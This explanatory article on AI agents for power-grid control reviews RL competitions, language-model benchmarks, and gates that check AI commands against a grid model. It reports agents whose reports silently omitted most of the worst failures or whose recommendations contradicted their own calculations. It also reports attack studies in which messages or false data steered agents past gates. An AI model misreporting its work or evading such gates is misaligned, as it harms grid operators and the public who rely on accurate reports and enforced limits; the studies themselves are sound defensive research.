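Contestants wrote programs that had to keep a simulated grid running for several days, in five-minute steps, as demand and generation changed. A blackout ended the run. In the first round, a program could only switch lines and rearrange the connections inside substations, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019).

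The most successful entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to favour actions with higher rewards. In 2019 the reward depended on the lines' spare capacity. Each line scored 1 − x², where x is its load as a fraction of its limit, and an overloaded line scored zero.

The competition's first grid had 20 lines and five generators. By 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the competition used a grid with 59 lines and 22 generators, and programs could also change the output of power stations. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won the final 2020 competition without any background in power systems.

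Several techniques from the early winners became standard, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). A program using them does nothing until the load on some line passes a threshold. A neural network then shortlists promising actions, and the program simulates each one before choosing. Some 2020 entries also returned the grid to its normal layout once it was safe. This limited one kind of side effect, because a layout that relieves one overload may be badly suited to the next fault.

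Much of the programs' skill came from simulating actions in advance. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a conventional program that tried a fixed list of 200 switching actions took second place in one part of the 2020 competition. The competition ran every year until 2023. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best programs failed more than 30 percent of the test scenarios.

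### What the score leaves out

A program that maximises a score receives no penalty for effects the score leaves out. If one of those effects tends to grow as the score improves, the program will increase it even though its software is working correctly.

The 2019 reward favoured lightly loaded lines, which raise the voltage, as they did in Spain in 2025. The table applies the reward to the line from the earlier Iberian example, assuming a limit of 1,000 MW.

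| | One line carrying 900 MW | Two lines carrying 450 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.19 | 1.60 |
| Reactive power | Draws 75 Mvar from the grid | Supplies about 52 Mvar to the grid |

Connecting the second line raises the score more than eightfold and leaves the area with about 127 Mvar more reactive power. The extra reactive power helps when the voltage is low and does harm when it is already high, but the score is the same in both cases. The figures are invented, and the competition's organisers did not report such a failure.

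Agents may neglect a side effect even when it is part of the score. In 2020 the score became a cost that included energy lost in the wires, payments for redispatch and a large charge for a blackout. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* notes that the agents kept the grid safe but did not continually try to reduce the energy losses. The likely reason is that avoiding a blackout improved the score much more.

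Some researchers tried a more general remedy: penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task required. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, deducted points when an action made other situations harder to reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compared how well an agent could pursue unrelated goals after an action and after doing nothing, and penalised any difference. Both methods worked in small computer games, but they depended heavily on the baseline against which the agent's behaviour was compared. A poor baseline could reward an agent for undoing its own useful work or for stopping changes made by others. Research slowed after about 2021 as researchers turned to language models, and neither method became a standard part of grid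 control. Doing nothing is a poor baseline on a grid because demand keeps changing. Engineers also know most of the quantities they want to protect, so they can set limits on voltage and reserves directly.

### Searching for the worst double failures

The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but engineers also want to know which double failures would do the most damage. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on this task. The tests used eight variants of a standard grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The grid's 46 lines and transformers can fail in 1,035 pairs. Each model could calculate the effects of only 80 pairs before submitting a list of the 20 worst.

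The researchers compared the models with simple programs without AI. The best of these programs checked the pairs of lines that carried the heaviest loads.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest loads first (no AI) | 52% | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 80 |
| Random choice (no AI) | 8% | 80 |
| Command-R-35B | 2% | 19 |
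| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% | 28 |

GPT-5.5's reports omitted, on average, 14 of the 20 worst pairs. A reader would not have noticed, because the model had checked every pair it listed by calculation, and someone would have had to calculate the other pairs to discover the omissions. The worst pair that GPT-5.5 found was on average 96 percent as severe as the true worst, compared with 93 percent for random choice.

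Command-R's failure was easier to see. It found 13 percent of the worst pairs but usually did not submit a report.

None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by redispatching power stations, although they had a tool for it. A simple program that redispatched them reduced the overload score by about 8 percent.

### Studying the seconds after a fault

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on dynamic studies, which follow voltage and power in the seconds after a disturbance. Each model attempted a task ten times.

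One task was to repair the computer model of a solar plant whose controls reacted so strongly that the model failed all eight quality tests. The agents could change only four settings and had five tries per run. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in every run, usually with a single change. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine runs.

In the other task, the agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and compare possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it in all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, never completed it. Most of the failures by Haiku and Qwen came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the short circuits. A reader would notice such a failure because the study would be unfinished.

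Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, by the calculation used earlier for the FAA's 68 installations.

In this task, combining two remedies worked less well than using one. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine that supplies or absorbs reactive power, and placing one at bus 26 kept the grid stable after the worst fault. Adding a second at bus 4 lowered the minimum voltage from 79 to 75 percent of normal and slightly raised the maximum. The published severity score rises from 0.084 to 0.932, but the voltages changed so little that the second figure may be a misprint for 0.093. Either figure would be worse than 0.084. The agents could report this side effect because they had simulated the two condensers together.

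A typical completed study took six to twelve minutes, depending on the model. That is fast enough for planning but often too slow for an emergency. In Germany in 2006, eight minutes passed between the start of the final rise in flow and the first trip.

### Answers that read well and are wrong

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gives AI agents no credit for their explanations. Trashchenkov argues that an agent can persuasively justify a relay setting that disconnects the wrong equipment, and that neither a person skimming the text nor a second language model grading it would notice. Instead, a program recalculates each answer and gives it zero if it breaks a physical or operating limit. Otherwise the score, up to 1, depends on how close the answer comes to the best known solution.

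The benchmark has 41 kinds of task, from calculating short-circuit currents to restoring supply after a fault. In June 2026, two commercial coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor with Composer 2.5, gave workable answers to all 41 newly generated cases. OpenCode, an open-source agent using a free DeepSeek model, did so for 40. But the cases were small, and the agents did not have to operate professional grid software.

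Cheaper models did worse, and their results depended heavily on the software used to run them. Trashchenkov ran four of these models in OpenCode and in Aider, a tool designed for editing code.

| Model | Average score in OpenCode | Average score in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Each score comes from a single run. The errors included a short-circuit current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke a battery's charge limits. An experienced engineer might notice the wrong current immediately but would have to work through the schedule to find the broken limits.

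The checking program was also wrong once, when it rejected an answer from three agents that had all correctly named the same faulty section of a network. The program's tests missed the error because their reference answers came from the same code. Trashchenkov now treats identical failures by every agent as a reason to inspect the task and the checker, although one such failure turned out to be a real weakness that the agents shared.

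### Larger grids and longer tasks

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (July 2026), Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles built an agent of the usual design and tested it on grids of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. A large transmission company's grid may have 10,000. They ran the agent with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks at six levels of difficulty. It produced results only for the two easiest levels on the 100-bus and 1,000-bus grids.

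| Task | Successful attempts on each of the smaller grids |
|---|---|
| Level 1: find every bus that can take a new load | GPT-5.4 10 of 10, DeepSeek 5 of 10 |
| Level 2: check reactive power for a new generator at each bus | Both 10 of 10 |
| Levels 3 to 6: test failures, calculate reserves or suggest remedies | No results |

Level 3 included an N-1 check of the area around a new load. GPT-5.4 focused on working out what counted as a failure and never submitted one to the power-flow program. It therefore did not complete the kind of check that E.ON Netz's staff had skipped in 2006.

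The failure on the larger grids came from the software around the language models, not the models themselves. The software copied the entire network for every calculation and described the grid in more text than the models could take in at once. Tsybina and colleagues say that a newer version can handle the two easiest levels on 10,000 buses, but they have not yet published those results.

DeepSeek's failures at level 1 began when it left out the reactive part of the new load. It noticed the mistake and requested a new calculation, but the software returned the stored results of the old one. Describing the correction in an explanation would have made the wrong numbers more convincing. Both models also made recommendations that did not match the calculated results, even when the calculations were correct. A reader could detect this only by comparing the recommendations with the solver's output.

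### Operator teams in a simulated nuclear plant

Unlike the grid studies, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone tries to mislead the agents. Five copies of one language model filled five jobs in a simulated nuclear control room, including senior reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker could send the team a series of messages, and the attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, regardless of what the agents had written.

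The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models. The team lost a safety function in 8.7 percent of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.5 35B, and 12.1 percent with Gemma 4 26B. These rates are for teams under deliberate attack and do not measure how often a team would fail in normal operation. All four models are relatively small, so larger ones might perform differently.

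At least one model failed in 50 of the sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses, and suggest that a panel of several could block any action that one of them rejected. But this pattern is close to what chance alone would produce. If the four models failed independently at these rates, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and there would very likely be no session in which all four failed. Each model ran through the replay only once, so the same model might have failed in different sessions on a second run. A panel could also block a command that the plant urgently needed.

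A separate experiment tested the safeguards, using new attacks for each model. In one test, the plant started in normal operation and the safety adviser was added to a team that already had all ten of the simulator's guardrails. With the adviser, the share of sessions in which the team lost a safety function fell from 20.8 percent to 1.4 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, but rose from 33.3 percent to 43.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from 72 sessions. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall, but it could explain the rise. The results are good evidence that a safeguard can work for one model and fail to help another, but much weaker evidence that it can do harm.

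A possible reason is that the adviser used the same model as the rest of the team, and a second opinion from the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. In the logs, Haiku's adviser approved many requests that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser vetoed.

### Wrong numbers passed from one agent to the next

Agents can also pass errors to one another without an attacker. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated three agents working in a chain on a rural network of about 100 buses. The first predicted demand and renewable generation, the second estimated voltages, and the third, a very small language model, used their figures to control batteries and limit wind and solar output every 15 minutes. The researchers inserted errors such as swapped values and wrong signs or units.

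Only 3 of 257 errors in the forecasts and voltage estimates led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the third agent's own messages. In the worst case, a mistake in units raised the voltage on seven buses above the limit of 105 percent of normal, to as much as 106.7 percent. No sensor was faulty, and none of the agents reported an error.

The number may be low partly because the third agent read summaries for six zones, so a wrong figure for one bus would often have changed little. An agent that controlled each bus separately might pass on more errors.

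GridAnchor is a checking layer that compares the agents' figures with measurements and a simplified model of the grid, then corrects actions it flags as unsafe. Over 16 simulated days, it kept every bus within its voltage limits, while 0.07 percent of voltages were outside the limits without protection. Several simpler detectors did almost as well when combined with the same correction step. A filter that adjusted every action without first checking for errors also prevented all violations, but it discarded about 50 percent more renewable energy than GridAnchor.

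GridAnchor mostly failed to detect messages that were outdated but consistent with one another. AWS's automation failed in a similar way in October 2025, when it applied an old but valid plan. Bahi and Masrur suggest adding independent forecasts, because a wrong forecast for a single bus barely shows up in the grid's measurements.

### Many operators using AI at once

An AI system that helps one company may have a different effect when most companies use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this with a simple model of a grid in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Generating companies choose how much to produce, and companies that buy on behalf of customers choose how much to use. The model adds up the benefit to customers, then subtracts the cost of generation and a penalty for any gap between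 supply and demand.

Tapia and colleagues modelled several uses of AI, including faster decisions, and only one caused a problem, which was letting companies consider more options and more information. If too many companies used AI this way, the whole system could settle into a stable but worse outcome. Companies without AI slowed the effect of the others' poor decisions. The researchers suggest limiting the range of actions open to an AI system, or using it first in less critical parts of the grid.

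They also stress that the result comes from one model and one way of representing AI. The companies' payoffs do not include overloaded lines or voltage, so the worse outcome is a loss of economic benefit, not a blackout.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes other ways agents on a grid could affect one another. Trading agents might all react to a price in the same way, or learn to keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to do so. These are hypothetical scenarios, so they help researchers decide what to test but do not show how likely such behaviour is.

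### What simulations cannot show

Most of these tests used grids with fewer than 100 buses, so performance on them is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a national grid. The 46 components in the double-failure test form 1,035 pairs, but a grid with 10,000 components would have about 50 million. An agent that could check 80 pairs would cover 8 percent of them in the test and almost none on the larger grid.

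The simulated physics is also simpler than that of a real grid. The double-failure test leaves out voltage and reactive power, so, like Korkali's model, it could not reproduce the Spanish cascade. The nuclear plant is simulated only with text and a set of rules, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces how a reactor behaves. GridAnchor calculates voltages more fully, but it uses the same plant model to produce the simulated results and to define the correct answer. The winning programs in RTE's competition likewise tested their actions in much the same model that was then used to score them, an advantage they would not have on a real grid.

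Most of the language models in these tests had successors by late 2026. These would probably search better and make fewer mistakes with the simulation software, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. But an operator cannot assume that a safeguard tested with an older model will work with a newer one, because the same adviser and guardrails gave very different results with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

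## Checking an AI's command against a model of the grid

An AI agent that sometimes chooses bad commands may still be usable on a grid if a separate program, called a gate, stops them. The AI only proposes commands, and the gate either sends each one to the equipment or refuses it. The AI has no other route to the controls.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that written instructions to a model can't replace such a check, because nothing forces the model to follow them. Dai and colleagues would have a generative model propose actions and a separate process with hard limits decide whether to take them. Their paper is conceptual, and it also argues for their own field, operations research. Three papers from August to November 2026 tested actual checks on AI commands for power systems.

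### Permission is not physical safety

One kind of gate checks whether the AI has permission to do something. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes such a gate between a language model and a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The model could use only nine listed tools and take up to five steps per request. Three of the tools needed an operator's approval, which covered one exact command, worked once and expired after five minutes. The gate also filled in the results from the grid calculations, so the language model could not invent them.

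These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the gate and retested one model, it carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that required approval. Without the gate, the calculations fully supported the numbers in only 39 percent of its answers.

But a permitted command can still be wrong. In three runs, an operator asked to simulate the loss of two lines, and the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The gate correctly held the proposal for approval, but it could not detect that a line was missing. The test program played the operator and approved what the model proposed, so the study does not show how often a person would have noticed the error. The restricted tools only ran simulations and forecasts, and none could switch a real line.

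### TwinGridShield's release rule

A different kind of gate calculates what a command would do to the grid. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, writes the rule for releasing a command as

G(x, a) = 1[schema(a)] × 1[f(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, including which lines are connected, the demand, the generation and the equipment limits, and a is the proposed action. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The schema test checks whether the command is well formed, for example whether it names a line that exists. The function f predicts the state of the grid after the action, and S is the set of safe states. The gate releases the command only if G equals 1, which requires the command to be well formed and the predicted state to be safe.

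A state belongs to S if it meets four conditions:

- The grid is still in one piece and the calculation has a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator is within its limits.
- Load shedding stays within one limit for the whole grid and another for critical customers.

Suppose an agent proposes opening one of the three identical lines from the earlier example, which together carry 2,100 MW and are each rated at 1,000 MW. The line exists and the command has the right form, so the schema test gives 1. The gate copies the current state, removes the line from the copy and calculates the new flows. It uses a DC power flow, a simplified method that assumes normal voltage everywhere and ignores reactive power. In this method, the flow on each line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends, divided by the line's reactance. Each remaining line would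 carry 1,050 MW, which is above its rating, so the second test gives 0 and so does G. The gate blocks the command, reports which limit it would have broken and passes the matter to a person or to a separately certified controller.

At 1,900 MW, the gate would release the same command, although the grid would then fail the N-1 rule, as the earlier example showed. The safe set does not include that rule, but an engineer could add it by repeating the calculation for each possible loss.

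The rule also works poorly when the grid is already outside S. If a line with a 1,000 MW rating is carrying 1,200 MW, an agent might propose a redispatch that brings it down to 1,050 MW. That is still outside S, so the gate rejects the redispatch and the line stays at 1,200 MW. For emergencies, a gate needs another rule that accepts an action if it reduces the danger without creating a new one.

Rafy proves that no released command can lead to an unsafe state under three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. Engineers can enforce the first two with access controls, but no grid model is exact.

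### None of 421, and what that proves

Rafy tested the gate on a standard grid with 14 buses and 20 lines and transformers. In 500 trials that represented an AI under attack, 421 of the proposed commands were unsafe. Rafy also ran the same commands through three other arrangements for comparison.

| Arrangement | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| No check | 421 |
| Check of the command's form | 421 |
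| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The text filter missed commands whose source contained no obvious warning signs. TwinGridShield checks a command's effect on the grid instead of the text, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker, a misleading document or a mistake led to the command. It also released every safe command, and its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

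However, the test used no language model. A random generator produced the commands, and Rafy had set it to choose an unsafe one 84 percent of the time. The figure of 421 therefore does not measure how often a real AI would propose something dangerous. The test also used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate, so it could not reveal errors in that model. As Rafy acknowledges, the zero shows that the software applied its rule correctly, but not that the rule keeps a real grid safe.

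In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged and judged the gate's decisions against a grid with different demand or lower line ratings.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted when demand was wrong | Unsafe actions accepted when ratings were too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The demand errors were random at each bus, up to the size shown, so some cancelled out, whereas the rating errors were all in the same direction. If the model rates a line at 1,000 MW but the line can carry only 800 MW, the gate will accept flows between 800 and 1,000 MW that overload the line.

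Real line ratings can be too high for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong assumption about the weather. Before the blackout of August 2003, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy calculated summer emergency ratings for many of its lines by assuming that a wind of 1.9 metres a second would cool them. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6 metres a second.

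An operator could make the gate treat every line as if its rating were 20 percent lower. This would have caught the rating errors in the table, but on a busy day it would also block useful commands on lines that could safely carry the power. Rafy leaves that trade-off to the operator and did not measure how often useful commands would be blocked.

### Ohio, August 2003: when the picture is wrong

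A gate that uses the same state estimate as the agent will usually make the same mistakes. Suppose the estimate shows three lines in service carrying 1,800 MW, but one of them has already tripped. The agent proposes opening another. The gate calculates that the two remaining lines will carry 900 MW each and approves. In reality only one line is left, and it has to carry all 1,800 MW even though it is rated for 1,000 MW.

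The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how a control room can end up with such a picture. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and parts of the United States had no power for two days. No AI was involved. The two main computer failures were in different organisations, and the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (April 2004), reconstructs both almost minute by minute.

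MISO, the regional grid operator, had a state estimator that did not automatically receive the status of every line. At about 12:15 it gave a poor result because it showed an Indiana line in service when the line was out. An analyst corrected this by 13:00 but forgot to restart the automatic runs. When colleagues restarted them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because it still showed the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio in service, though the line had tripped at 14:02. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said that the line was in service, so an engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with the line connected. A phone call to PJM, the neighbouring grid operator, established that the line was out. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade became uncontrollable.

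The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line did not significantly affect flows around Cleveland and Akron, where the blackout started. It mattered only because the error about that line kept MISO from checking the rest of its region.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped soon after 14:14, and no other alarm warned the operators. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the same frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

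FirstEnergy then lost three major lines in 36 minutes.

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the lines exceeded its emergency rating, although Star–South Canton had exceeded its normal rating. Each touched a tree that had grown too tall, which a gate that compares flows with ratings cannot detect. After the first trip, FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but the company did not routinely run the calculation that would have shown this.

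People outside FirstEnergy's control room had better information. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned to say that the Star–South Canton line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called about what looked like line trips nearby, and MISO and PJM called about possible overloads.

The two computer failures would have affected a gate differently. FirstEnergy's computers mostly went on collecting correct measurements after the alarms failed, so a gate that read them directly could have had better information than the operators did. A gate that relied on MISO's estimator would often have had no valid picture of the grid. The estimator was effectively out of use for nearly four hours, and refusing every command until it recovered, though cautious, would have blocked action that was needed in that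 time. One of the investigators told the Los Angeles Times (*Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*) that the trouble would probably have stayed local if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio. That was about an eighth of the company's load, and a gate with a load-shedding limit meant for ordinary days might have refused the command.

### A gate with its own evidence

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens to a gate when someone corrupts the data it shares with the agent. The simulated network had 123 buses and 26 solar plants with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. The plants' output had been capped, and the requests were to let groups of them produce more, which would raise the local voltage. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage above 105 percent of normal anywhere in the network. Xia kept a "true" grid hidden from the gates and gave them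 a separate model built from the operator's records and measurements.

The study used 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit. With accurate data, an ordinary gate that calculated the new voltages and checked for bad measurements approved 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones. When the solar plants' data were false, it approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. Local networks have few meters, so there may be few other readings to check a false one against.

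The alternative gate uses readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by a separate channel. At each of four points, it requires that

y + Δv ≤ V + τ

where y is the voltage on the independent meter, Δv is the rise the model predicts from the request, V is the limit and τ is a tolerance, which was zero in the main test. Suppose the state estimate gives 102.5 percent of normal and the predicted rise is 1.5 points. The ordinary gate expects 104 percent and approves. If the independent meter reads 104.2 percent, the same rise would take the voltage to 105.7 percent, and the alternative gate rejects the request.

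The gate checks readings at the four points where the model predicts the largest voltage rise, rather than those with the highest estimated voltage, because false data could move the apparent peak. If the readings pass, the gate can also carry out a quarter or half of the request and compare the actual voltage change with the prediction.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
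|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary gate that asks the solar plants again | 94% | 3% |
| Gate that only looks for disagreement between the independent meters and the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Gate that recalculates from the independent meters, with a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

The 22 percent rejection rate for safe requests may overstate the rate in ordinary use, because every safe request in the study was within 1 percent of the limit. Most of the rejected requests were very close to the limit, where a small meter error decides the result. Xia suggests reserving the independent check for such cases.

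How a gate uses the extra readings matters as much as having them. Xia also fed the same four readings into the state estimator alongside the false data, but they corrected only about a sixth of the error that the false data had caused. With both methods set to reject a similar share of safe requests, the gate let through 32 percent of unsafe requests when it relied on the estimator and 8 percent when it used the readings directly.

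### When the attacker knows the gate

Those false data were designed to mislead the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the simulated attacker full knowledge of each gate and let it adapt. The original independent gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests. Its voltage readings were sound, but its prediction of the rise still depended partly on the solar plants' own reports. Xia changed the calculation to start from the operator's limits for the plants, which the attacker could not alter. On 143 new unsafe requests, the adapted attacks got 20 percent past the revised independent gate and 78 percent past the estimator with the extra meters.

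Most of the over-limit requests that the corrected gate still approved exceeded the limit only slightly. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5 percent, the independent gate approved 1.7 percent and the estimator approved 43 percent. The 1.7 percent is an average over repeated meter readings, which is why it amounts to less than one request. But 20 percent is still far worse than 3.1 percent, and a better attack may exist, because the attacker searched only a fixed set of 18 possibilities per case.

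Ordinary mistakes in a utility's records also led both gates to approve unsafe requests. Local networks have three live wires, or phases, and the records sometimes list a solar plant on the wrong one. With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12 percent. The customers' meters helped less here because the records of each meter's phase can contain the same mistakes.

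### Three Claude models as the proposer

In November 2026 Xia put Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in the agent's role. The models could consult the state estimate, predict the effect of a request and read the independent meters before deciding what to do. When the data were false, a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. Without any gate, the Claude models read the independent meters in at least 89 percent of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit.

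The weakness was that checking remained optional. When Xia added a note saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all beside the solar plants rather than where the model predicted the largest rise. The note did not mislead Opus. Written instructions to check did not reliably reduce the wrong-phase errors. With the instructions, violations out of 23 unsafe requests fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

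The independent gate removed seven violations and added none when applied to decisions the models had made without one. But the models were so cautious that, in safe cases with honest data, they released only 68 to 76 percent of the requested power, compared with 96 percent for the simple program behind the gate.

In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet had the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. The gate had wrongly approved nearly all of these requests, mostly because of wrong-phase records. A compulsory gate is still useful for agents that don't check. A program that never used the tool caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was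 compulsory, although the program then released no power at all.

These tests used one family of models, 50 cases per condition and tools that Xia designed. The attackers did not adapt to the models' checks.

### What these gates leave out

Rafy's TwinGridShield and Xia's gate both calculate the grid's state after it has settled, so neither checks whether the grid would survive the seconds before that. TwinGridShield does not calculate voltage. It would have passed the export cuts that helped raise the voltage in Spain in 2025, as long as no line or generator exceeded its limit. Xia's gate does calculate voltage, but its simulation keeps transformer taps fixed during each action. In Spain, taps that had not yet moved may explain the trip near Granada.

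Neither gate models relays. At Landesbergen in 2006, a gate that used only E.ON Netz's higher limits would have approved the coupling that set off the blackout. The data centres in Virginia pose a similar problem. A command might leave every line within its rating but cause a voltage dip that makes large customers disconnect. Predicting this would require those customers' settings, which grid companies often don't have.

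TwinGridShield's prototype handles only three kinds of action: redispatch, opening a line and load shedding. It has no command for connecting a line or joining two busbars, so it could not have assessed the Landesbergen coupling or the Spanish operator's reconnection of lines. It also checks each action separately. Suppose a line with a 1,000 MW rating carries 900 MW, and two agents each propose a change that would add 60 MW. If the gate tests both against the same snapshot, each passes because it appears to bring the line to only 960 MW, but together they bring it to 1,020 MW. To catch this, the gate would have to check the commands in sequence and include each approved change in the next calculation, even if the measurements don't show it yet.

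Both studies also leave out neighbouring grids. Rafy's test grid has 14 buses, and Xia studied a single local network. A real gate would need current data from other companies. MISO needed such data in 2003, when it had wrong information about a line in an area that PJM was responsible for monitoring.

Better evidence also takes time to collect. TwinGridShield decides in under a millisecond from data it already has, but reading customers' meters on demand takes minutes. A partial trial also acts on the real grid, and in 7 of the 1,027 runs in which the Claude models made their own partial trials, the trial briefly pushed the voltage over the limit. The independent check therefore suits a solar plant that can wait for permission to produce more. It would have been too slow for the last two minutes before the German line tripped in 2006, when the operators had to either act on an untested guess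 or do nothing.

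## Tests and limits before an AI may act

A gate approves or blocks one command at a time. Before that, someone has to decide whether a machine should have any authority to switch a line. American grid companies already follow a procedure for deciding this for remedial action schemes, the pre-approved automation that takes a fixed action when defined conditions occur. A simple scheme might monitor the two lines that carry a power station's output and reduce that output if either line trips.

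### How the grid approves automation now

The procedure is a reliability standard called PRC-012-2, which FERC made binding under the Federal Power Act with its order *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). FERC had ruled parts of an earlier set of rules unenforceable. According to *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by the utility engineers Henneberg and Erwin, FERC called those parts "fill in the blank" and objected that they gave duties to the wrong regional bodies. The current text, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), specifies who must do each step and by when.

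| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design, settings and studies | Owner | Before first use and before any functional change |
| Review them | Reliability coordinator | Within four months, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Resolve every problem the review finds | Owner | Before the scheme goes into service |
| Check the scheme against the grid as it is now | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
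| Analyse each operation and each failure to operate | Owner | Within 120 days |
| Test that the whole scheme works | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for low-impact schemes |

The reliability coordinator oversees a wide area of the grid. It reviews the scheme because it knows more about neighbouring networks than the scheme's owner does and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

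A scheme can fail to act when the grid needs it, or act when nothing is wrong. To test for the first failure, engineers assume that one component of the scheme breaks. The grid must still meet its normal requirements, so owners often install duplicate components. To test for the second, engineers assume that one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme. The grid must then remain stable, without a cascade, and keep its line loadings and voltages within limits. In the earlier example of three lines carrying 2,100 MW, a scheme that could open a line because of one bad sensor would fail this test, because opening the line would overload the other two. The owner could fix this by requiring two of three sensors to agree. Schemes that could not contribute to a cascade even if they misfired are exempt from both tests.

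After each operation, the owner must determine whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it worked as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had any unintended or adverse effects on the grid.

### Where a learning system does not fit

Most of these steps work because a remedial action scheme responds to the same conditions in the same way every time. Reviewers can read its logic and compare each condition with the action it triggers, but they can't do this with a neural network because it has no readable list of conditions and actions.

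Under PRC-012-2, a change to a scheme's logic sends it back for review, unless the change only corrects an error. Moving a trigger from 500 to 450 MW does not require a review. Retraining a neural network is closer to a change of logic, because it can alter the response to any input even if the engineers intended a small adjustment. If a company retrained its AI every week and each review took the full four months, it would have about 17 newer versions by the time the coordinator approved the first.

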